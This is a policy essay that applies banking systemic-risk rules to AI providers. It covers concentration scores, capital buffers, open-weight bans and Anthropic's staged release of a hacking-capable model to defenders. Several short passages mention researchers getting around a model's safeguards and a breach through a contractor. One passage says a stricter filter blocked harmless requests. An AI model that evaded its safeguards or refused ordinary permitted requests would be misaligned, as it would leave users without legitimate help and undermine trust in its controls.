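| Substitutability | Essential services that use it and have no tested fallback | 2,000 | 100 | 500 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Complexity | AI agents able to act in customers' systems | 10 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 2 million | 2,000 |
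| Foreign activity | Yearly revenue from abroad | $100 billion | $35 billion | 3,500 | $2 billion | 200 |
| Overall score | | | | 1,900 | | 2,340 |

Provider B is more important than A, although a regulator who looked only at revenue would start with A. If the regulator copied the Basel cap of 500 points on substitutability, B's score would fall to 1,240, below A's. The cap may make sense for banks, but for AI providers it would hide the most important factor, whether customers have an alternative provider.

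The cut-off of 130 wouldn't work either. The average score in a sample is 10,000 divided by the number of firms, which is 133 for 75 banks, so the Basel cut-off picks out banks of roughly above-average importance. For five AI providers the average is 2,000, and any firm with more than 1.3% of the sector would be on the list. The scores also measure only each firm's share of the sector. If every hospital in the country doubled its use of AI, each provider's share and score might stay the same, even though an outage would do twice as much harm. An AI score should therefore include some absolute measures, such as the number of hospitals that couldn't admit patients without a given provider.

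Mehta acknowledges that it took decades of regulatory reporting before anyone could measure the links between banks, and that equivalent measurements for AI don't exist yet.

The score also does not measure the risk of misuse. A small laboratory whose model could help someone design a pathogen might have no customers and score close to zero, because its closure would disrupt no one. A list based on such scores helps with outages and dependence, but governments would need a separate list for dangerous capabilities.

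### The EU's other meaning of "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act and financial regulators use the term "systemic risk" differently. In finance, it means a disruption that spreads through the financial system and damages the wider economy. Under the Act, it covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then evaluate it, test it against attacks and report serious incidents.

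Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this definition is too narrow. In finance, they say, systemic risk is about how institutions interact, so defining it by the properties of single models ignores decades of research. A smaller model that runs inside critical infrastructure may escape the rules, while a huge model with few users falls under them. If Provider B trained its models with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, for example, regulators wouldn't presume any systemic risk, although 1,200 essential services would have no tested fallback if it failed. The Act lets regulators consider other criteria, but Hacker and colleagues say these remain tied to the most advanced models.

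Their criticism is right about dependence but less convincing about misuse, since a model's ability to help an attacker does depend on the model. The Act's threshold is a rough way to find dangerous capabilities. Like every compute threshold, it can separate models with similar capabilities, and it would catch GPT-5 but miss the nearly as capable Kimi K2.5. Problems arise when officials assume that society can't do without a model on the EU's list, or that it can do without a model that isn't listed.

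### Which bank rules have an AI counterpart

| Rule for banks | Closest AI counterpart | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extra capital | Cash set aside to keep servers running; stricter uptime standards | Cannot undo a leak of weights or data |
| Loss-absorbing debt | The same kind of debt, for a provider that runs out of money | No use when the harm isn't financial |
| Living will | Plan to move customers, shut down a model and control who gets the weights | Cannot recall copies that are already outside the company |
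| Stress test | Outage drills across a sector; simulated attacks | Testers may not think of the next real attack |
| Limit on lending to one borrower | Limit on the share of essential services that use one model | Needs enough providers to share the work |
| Emergency loans from the central bank | Spare computing capacity, for outages | None for a leak or a model out of control |

Capital is the most important tool in bank regulation and the hardest to apply to AI. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, explain that a bank's losses are all in money, so one reserve can cover any of them, and each extra euro of capital covers another euro of loss. Money lost today can also be made up later. Harms from AI agents (models that take actions as well as giving answers), such as stolen records and broken laws, can't be added together. Human review reduces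 some of them and the ability to reverse a transaction reduces others, but neither safeguard can replace the other. Some harm is also permanent. A reserve can compensate patients whose records an agent has leaked, but the records remain public, as would leaked model weights.

They conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, for example by never giving an agent access to the records. Their mathematical proof assumes that review can't catch an irreversible action before it happens. That is realistic for software that acts in milliseconds but less so for a large bank transfer that has to wait for a person's approval, so the proof covers fewer cases than the conclusion suggests.

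Even where money would help, a reserve based on average losses could be far too small. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, attackers cause 3% of incidents but 98% of the worst 1%, because a successful attack makes harmful actions more likely and harder to detect, and also widens the damage. One incident in 1,000 causes a loss more than 210 times the average. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration, but the pattern is plausible for any system with intelligent enemies.

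The counterpart works better for ordinary outages. The Federal Reserve justified its surcharges by arguing that a bank whose failure would do five times as much harm as another's should be a fifth as likely to fail. A regulator could apply this to uptime. If 1% downtime is acceptable for a provider that customers can easily replace, a provider whose outages do ten times the harm should be down no more than 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's API was down at about eight times that rate.

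Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research in California, offers the most complete translation of the banking rules. The proposal covers AI that developers use inside their own companies, and includes a "Systemically Important AI Institution" tier for laboratories whose failure or compromise would have wide consequences. Developers in this tier would face stricter requirements. In place of capital, Mehta wants safety buffers, meaning more testing, more independent audits and tighter limits on what a model may do, in proportion to its risk. The size of the buffer depends partly on "effective compute-at-risk":

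training compute × autonomy × reach,

where autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A model trained with 10²⁶ effective operations, with autonomy 0.8 and reach 0.1, gets 8 × 10²⁴. If someone leaked its weights and its reach rose to 1, the figure would rise tenfold, but by then no buffer could help. Mehta sets a minimum value for reach so that a powerful model in a locked room never counts as harmless.

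Another measure counts the hours that expert testers have spent attacking the model, and gives more weight to testers who are independent and have deep access. An hour with full access to the model's weights counts as 1, while an hour with only ordinary API access counts as 0.2. Mehta calls these values placeholders. Developers with little testing must hold larger buffers, which is sensible because it gives them a reason to test more.

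Requirements would also tighten when AI capabilities surge across the sector and relax when progress slows, much as some bank capital rules tighten during lending booms. If racing causes these surges, this would slow developers when racing is most dangerous. No existing AI rule does anything similar.

Banks have gamed their own risk measures by choosing favourable assumptions, and Mehta expects AI developers to try the same. Bank regulators responded by setting a floor, so a bank that calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own model can't go below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the bank's model gives €500 billion and the standard method gives €1 trillion, the bank has to use €725 billion. An AI regulator could similarly require every developer to publish a score calculated by a standard method next to its own. But nobody can yet check claims about a model's autonomy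 nearly as confidently as accountants can check a bank's assets. Mehta concedes that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could give false assurance, and proposes pilot exercises to find out whether they mean anything.

Nagaraj and Lee mainly recommend limiting dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. Similarly, a bank usually may not lend one borrower more than 25% of its core capital. An AI version of this rule might bar any model from supporting more than 40% of a country's hospitals. That would require at least three providers, so the rule would be impossible to obey if a restriction left only two. This is the one banking tool that directly conflicts with concentration, but it would help less than it seems to if the three providers' models made many of the same mistakes.

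None of these rules stops a provider from overcharging customers or refusing to serve them. Vipra and Korinek propose treating the producers of the most advanced models somewhat like public utilities, with reasonable prices, quality standards, disclosure and equal access. A water company, for example, can't cut off a household over the owner's politics. Equal access would need exceptions for customers who want to build weapons, and whoever writes the exceptions gains some of the power the rule was meant to limit. Vipra and Korinek also want competition authorities to keep the market open to new firms, so that no provider's position is guaranteed.

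Such a system would also need someone to run it. Mehta's American version gives the legal work to the export-control agency BIS and the technical work to CAISI, the government's testing centre, though Mehta acknowledges that neither has the power to demand reports of AI incidents. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, a private body that American brokerage firms fund and a government agency oversees. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single one can easily dominate it. A similar body with only five members could more easily be run for their benefit.

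### Critical suppliers to finance

Britain and the EU already supervise some technology companies because banks depend on them. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The first four, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, came under the regime on 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Bank of England and two other regulators can demand information, assess the companies' resilience and set rules for them. The companies must run resilience tests and regular self-assessments, according to Tech Monitor.

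In November the Treasury designated five more critical third parties, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The first four are cloud companies, although Google also builds frontier models. The law lets the Treasury add any number of companies at any time, so whether the regime covers a particular AI developer depends on the current list.

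The EU's version is part of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In November 2025 European regulators designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The list included no specialist AI developers, but at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such developers were likely to come under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

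The case for adding them is strong. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that by late 2024 about three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI, and that foundation models, which are large general models adaptable to many tasks, made up about a sixth of the uses. Shelby, at the University of Oxford, points out that no single bank can see how many others rely on the same model, but a supervisor can. Existing AI rules mostly cover whether a model is accurate and fair, not what a bank does when the model is unavailable.

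Shelby also identifies a kind of failure that these regimes could easily miss. They mostly measure how long a service is down, but a model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, because its provider has changed it or because its customers have changed. When Fable 5 came back in July with a stricter filter that also blocked harmless requests, a monitor that checked only whether the service responded would not have detected the problem. Supervisors of AI developers would need to set limits for errors as well as downtime.

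These regimes have two further gaps. They cover only what the companies supply to finance, so a hospital that uses the same provider benefits only indirectly. The designated firms are also mostly local subsidiaries of American companies, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have. British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate (*UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech*, Insurance Journal, 2026). But neither could have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the order to cut off foreigners came from the US government.

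### Whether concentrated banking systems have fewer crises

People who expect a few large AI developers to be safer can cite evidence from banking. *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Thorsten Beck, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine, 2006) covers 69 countries and 47 banking crises from 1980 to 1997. It found that crises were less likely where the three largest banks held a bigger share of bank assets, even after controlling for economic conditions and regulation. One explanation is that a bank with few rivals earns high profits, which cushion its losses and give its owners more to lose if it fails.

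In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argue that this ignores the borrowers. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between a safe project that pays $120 for certain and a gamble that pays $130 half the time and nothing otherwise. If it owes the bank $105, the safe project leaves it $15 and the gamble $12.50 on average, so it chooses the safe project. If it owes $115, the safe project leaves $5 and the gamble $7.50 on average, so it gambles, and half the time the bank loses its money. Banks with few rivals charge more, so in this theory concentration makes their loans riskier.

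The two sides are partly talking about different things, because concentration is not the same as a lack of competition. Beck and colleagues also found more crises in countries whose rules restricted competition between banks, so those rules were the harmful part. This is a problem for anyone who uses the study to defend a restriction on AI developers, because such a restriction also holds competitors back. *Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?* (Klaus Schaeck, Martin Čihák and Simon Wolfe, 2009) measured competition directly in 45 countries. It also found fewer crises where competition was stronger, but it found more where concentration was higher, which contradicts Beck and colleagues' result on concentration.

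The 2008 crisis didn't settle whether having a few large banks makes a financial system more fragile. Canada and Iceland both had a few large banks, but none of Canada's failed, while Iceland's three largest all collapsed within about a week.

I would put little weight on any of this for AI.

Economists have studied dozens of banking crises and still disagree, and there has been no comparable AI crisis to study. AI failures spread through shared software rather than through loans and frightened depositors, as bank failures do. The idea most likely to apply to AI is that owners who expect large future profits have a reason to be careful, but this holds only if they expect to bear the losses themselves.

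### Too big to fail

Investors who expect the government to rescue a company have less reason to worry about its risks. The Basel Committee gives this as one reason for its rules. An implicit guarantee encourages risk-taking, weakens the discipline that lenders impose and distorts competition, which makes trouble more likely.

Suppose lenders think an AI company has a 4% chance of failing in a given year, and that they would lose half their money if it did. They will want about two percentage points of extra interest to cover the risk. If they think there is a 75% chance that the government would repay them, they will want only half a point, which saves the company $1.5 billion a year on $100 billion of debt. A smaller rival that nobody would rescue pays the full two points. A restriction that leaves few providers makes a rescue more likely, and the expected rescue helps those providers stay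 ahead. Official designation could strengthen the effect by showing lenders which companies the government considers indispensable, which is why bank regulators combine the label with requirements for extra capital and for debt that regulators can cancel.

In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked of AI, "is this industry becoming another too big to fail?" (The Star, *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now*, 2026). Schmid was worried about how the industry finances itself. In the same article, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said that spending on data centres was still less than half the size of the American housing boom at its peak, relative to the economy, but was growing faster than housing did.

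John Williams of the New York Fed wasn't especially worried about the AI boom, because highly profitable companies are doing much of the spending and can carry the debt. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed called the scale and growth of the investment potentially very worrisome, and noted that many of the commitments are only announcements, according to The Next Web's *Fed can't agree on how worried to be about the AI boom*. Williams's argument fits Google and Microsoft better than it fits Anthropic, whose $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases equal about 11 years of revenue at its October rate.

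These officials are talking about debt, which can make a company too big to fail even if nobody needs its product. Critics of nonproliferation have more reason to fear the failure of a company whose lenders could easily absorb the loss but whose customers have no substitute. In that case, a government can save the service without saving the owners. A bank's main product is its promise to repay depositors, which is worthless once people stop believing it, but an AI model works just as well after its owner goes bankrupt, provided that someone pays for the electricity and staff. If that costs $2 billion a month, a protected reserve of $6 billion would give administrators three months to find a buyer.

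A living will for an AI provider would therefore be easier to write than a bank's in one way, but it would need a clause that a bank's does not. In an ordinary bankruptcy, administrators sell the company's assets to the highest bidder, but an AI provider's most valuable asset may be model weights whose spread the government has spent years preventing. The plan has to specify who may buy the weights, who guards them until the sale, and what happens if no acceptable buyer comes forward.

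## Two restrictions judged: a ban on open weights and release to defenders first

In 2026 American officials debated whether to stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. That year Anthropic gave a model with dangerous hacking skills to selected defenders before it sold anything similar to the public. Only the second restriction has been put into practice, but the same questions apply to both.

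### The argument over open weights

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard, displacing Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the options included sanctions and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) cites two specialists, one at OpenAI, who doubt that distillation explains K3's performance.

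Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then urged Washington not to restrict open weights, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. Their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), used the critics' argument that concentration creates a few single points of failure. Some signatories have an obvious interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Microsoft rents servers to companies that host open ones. OpenAI and Google are more surprising signatories. Uren repeats a claim from an anonymous source close to the administration that the leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

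Anthropic refused to sign, and its rivals accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He argued that barring American companies from using Chinese open models would protect Anthropic from competition and do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

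By autumn, most public proposals were closer to Amodei's than to a ban. Senate negotiators were discussing a duty on companies to design safe products, with a role for federal courts, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, as reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). An August essay on the website Tech Policy Press went furthest. It called a ban on open models a terrible idea but proposed a legal prohibition on any model that fails a risk review, which hosting sites and cloud companies would enforce.

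The effect of a ban on open weights depends heavily on what its threshold measures. If the law forbids publishing any model above a given level of general ability, open models stop improving at that level while closed ones continue. The best open model was about three months behind the best closed model on 3 December, and with a fixed ceiling it would be 27 months behind two years later. If the law forbids publishing only models with a specific dangerous skill, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, a developer can remove that skill and publish the model without it, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking. The second rule would reduce competition far less, but it requires a test that can detect the skill.

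### Legal routes

Export controls are the quickest route, because the Commerce Department can impose them without Congress. But US export rules generally don't cover anything already published, and the abandoned Diffusion Rule explicitly exempted published weights. A control therefore has to stop an American developer before it publishes, which is why Khawam's argument about chokepoints matters. It can't stop a developer in Beijing. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would limit what American companies may send it, but they could still download its models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think Beijing's support for open weights deliberately exploits the lack of American legal tools for regulating them.

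A licensing law would be clearer, but it might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that licensing the publication of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. A court could distinguish weights from source code, because people write and read source code to explain ideas to each other and nobody reads billions of weights. Vagle's advice is sensible even if weights are not speech, because the protections would also limit the favouritism that informal licensing invites.

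Neither route settles what an official does when the test is wrong. Suppose a test mistakenly clears one dangerous model in ten, and developers submit ten such models over several years. The chance that at least one gets through is 65%, and nobody can recall a model once it is released. With an error rate of one in fifty, the chance is still 18%.

### China's position

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule on open weights would mostly bind less important developers. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains why Beijing has allowed these models. Open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve many users while training the next model. Webster thinks the government could certainly stop these releases, so officials must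 have considered the risks of models like Kimi K3 acceptable.

That may be changing. In early July China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. On 16 October it published a draft list that would add 40 technologies to its export controls, prohibiting 14 and restricting 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The 23 AI entries include a ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports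 that the controls cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. A Chinese company could then sell foreigners access to such a model but not let them run it themselves, which is how the leading American companies already operate.

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open weights and discusses what this means for AI sovereignty. Such a shift would matter a lot to countries that turned to open models after the June order against Anthropic. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised borderless access, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. Rio can keep running that model whatever Beijing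 decides, but if Beijing ends open releases, the city's next model will depend on a Chinese or American company's API.

The draft is not final, and Chinese releases have continued since, including the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to settle on tiers that allow free release of basic capabilities, require a security review for frontier ones and limit the most sensitive to domestic use. Amodei and several senators want something fairly similar for the United States.

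### The safe-harbour alternative

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, argues for more American open models. The leading labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the paper's proposal, labs that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

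For limiting concentration, this is better than a ban, because it adds suppliers and hosts while a ban removes them. But the schedule has to be fast enough to matter. A lab that published the equivalent of its best model from six months earlier would still trail Kimi, though some American customers would accept that to get a supplier outside Beijing's control. The safe harbour would also let the few firms at the frontier talk to each other more. If drafted broadly, it could protect agreements about prices or release dates, so Congress would have to limit it to security and safety.

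### Judging a limit on publishing weights

The American law judged in the table would require any model above a capability threshold to pass a government-approved test before anyone publishes its weights.

| Question | Likely effect | Reason | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added concentration | Small if the test covers dangerous skills only, large if it caps general ability | Losing every open-weight developer would raise the concentration index by roughly 400 points, four times the merger threshold | Survey shares; judgement about who would leave |
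| Shared failure | Slightly worse | Some open-weight developers train distinct models, though distillation makes these more like the leaders' | Judgement |
| Supply interruption | Worse | Nobody can switch off a model that a hospital runs itself | Evidence from the June shutdown |
| Breach | Likely within a few years | One wrong pass is permanent, and foreign developers don't take the test | Judgement about error rates |
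| Power | More for the testing agency | It could delay a disfavoured developer, unless the law sets deadlines and court review | Judgement |
| Other countries | Worse for those that run their own models | They would have fewer models to adapt | Evidence that they depend on published weights |
| Misuse avoided | Almost none if the US acts alone | Attackers can download a better Chinese model | Evidence on model rankings |
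| Oversight gained | Some | Officials would learn of a dangerous skill before release, but could not watch anyone use the model afterwards | Judgement |

The concentration estimate could be too low. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the open-model developer Reflection, puts three providers' share of API use by American companies at about 88% in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). If the three were equal in size and all other providers disappeared, the index would rise by about 750 points. A ban would probably raise it by less, because not all of the other 12% goes to open models.

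For the United States acting alone, a cap on general ability is a bad trade-off. It would reduce competition, and because the best American open model was nearly three months behind Kimi on 3 December, attackers could still download equally capable models elsewhere. A narrow test of whether a model helps with pathogens is easier to defend, even if the United States adopts it alone, because it would reduce competition so little. It would still do little good until China applied something similar.

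China's decision could therefore reverse the verdict. If Beijing's final rules kept the most capable weights at home, American developers would become the main source of open models, and an American rule could delay attackers by months. Officials should wait for the final Chinese list before voting on any broad restriction, and meanwhile try to agree on a test with Beijing. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too.

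The verdict also depends on which kind of misuse is the main worry. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, expects criminals to use open models for hacking and thinks governments would act long before the damage became catastrophic. He finds bioterrorism scarier but is reassured that most bioterrorists are very bad at it. Amodei fears that a model could make them better within weeks, while defences take years. If evaluators found an open model that did this reliably, even a cap that greatly harmed competition would be justified, provided it covered nearly every developer able to build such a model. If published models could already do it, a new threshold would come too late, and the money should go to screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

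### How Anthropic chose the first defenders

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It believed that its Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking to sell openly, so it let selected organisations use the model first to find and fix flaws in their own software. *Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.

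All twelve named partners have their headquarters in the United States. One is a bank, and none is a hospital or a water or power company. Starting with software makers made sense because a fix from Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects everyone who installs the update, including organisations outside Glasswing, while a hospital that scanned its own systems would protect only itself. But that reasoning doesn't apply to software that a hospital commissioned for its own use, or to old systems whose makers no longer issue updates.

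On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, after weeks of discussion with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. The expanded programme covers more than 15 countries and better represents communications and hardware companies. 9to5Mac (2026) reports that it includes Samsung and NATO. A security requirement is a reasonable way to prevent leaks, but it will tend to exclude the organisations with the worst security, which need the most help.

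The newcomers had only a week before Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. The head start continued after that only because of Fable 5's safeguards.

### What the head start produced

According to Anthropic, by 2 June the roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. That figure counts only flaws found, and fixing them is much harder. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are the best-documented success. In July the developers of the Linux kernel disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. According to Uren's newsletter, AI tools probably found them, though nobody has confirmed it. The newsletter also mentions that OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

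Ten thousand flaws among 50 partners is about 200 each. A partner that can repair, test and ship ten fixes a week would need 20 weeks and finish in late August. Open-weight models have usually matched closed ones at hacking after four to eight months, which would be between August and December. So this partner would finish just after the earliest likely date, and one that joined in June with the same backlog would finish in late October. These rates are invented, and some companies are much faster, but the head start seems to have been about long enough for good engineering teams and too short for everyone else.

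Fixing flaws also puts people who are slow to update at risk. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack machines that still run the old one. Someone who installs updates once a year may be worse off after many fixes are released, at least for a while.

Within days of Fable 5's general release, researchers at Amazon, itself a partner, got around the model's safeguards, which led to the June shutdown. Nobody has reported an attack that used the bypass. Still, the episode shows that the protection in the second stage, a filter on a model open to millions of strangers, was easier to get past than limiting access to a short list of known users.

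### Judging release to defenders first

| Question | Likely effect | Reason | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added concentration | Small | The partners included rivals such as Google and Microsoft, and a similar model went on sale after nine weeks | Judgement |
| Shared failure | Some | Partners who search with one model will miss the same flaws, though OpenAI's programme adds another | Judgement, from studies of shared errors |
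| Supply interruption | Little at first, serious in June | Few organisations depended on the preview, but the June order stopped the models that followed | Evidence |
| Breach | On the first day, and reversible | A private group got in through a contractor's employee, and Anthropic could close the accounts | Evidence |
| Power | More for Anthropic | It chose the partners, and an organisation it refused had nowhere to appeal | Judgement |
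| Other countries | Unequal, then less so | The named launch partners were all American, but the programme reached more than 15 countries by June | Evidence |
| Misuse avoided | Modest and temporary | Other models could do some of the same work, and open models were only months behind | Judgement |
| Oversight gained | Good over use, poor over selection | Anthropic could watch about 200 known users on its own servers, but nobody outside could review its choices | Judgement |

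*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, raises the best objection to the misuse entry. It questions whether closing off one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. For simpler hacking tasks, it probably controls only who has easy access, as the security experts' June letter suggested. But fully automatic attacks needed Anthropic's models at the time, so the restriction did keep that capability from attackers.

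Glasswing was worth doing. It lasted weeks, its breach did no known damage, and it produced fixes that also reached people outside it. Its main fault was its choice of recipients. Adding hospitals and utilities in a second round in April, with paid engineers to install the fixes, would have done more good than adding another 50 technology companies in June. A public body could also have published the criteria for joining and heard complaints from those left out.

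This verdict depends on several assumptions, and the one about timing is the weakest. If an open model had matched Mythos Preview after one month, partners would have fixed perhaps a fifth of their backlog, and everyone else would have faced attackers without warning. If Anthropic had limited the model to its partners for three years, those companies would have gained a lasting advantage over their competitors, and the resulting concentration of power would outweigh the other considerations.

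Staged release also suits software much better than biology, since a head start of two months would be almost worthless to vaccine makers.

The way Anthropic gave access matters as much as its choice of partners. If each organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. That risk is tolerable for accounts, which Anthropic can close, so widening the list was the right decision. Widening it would have been wrong if partners had received copies of the weights.
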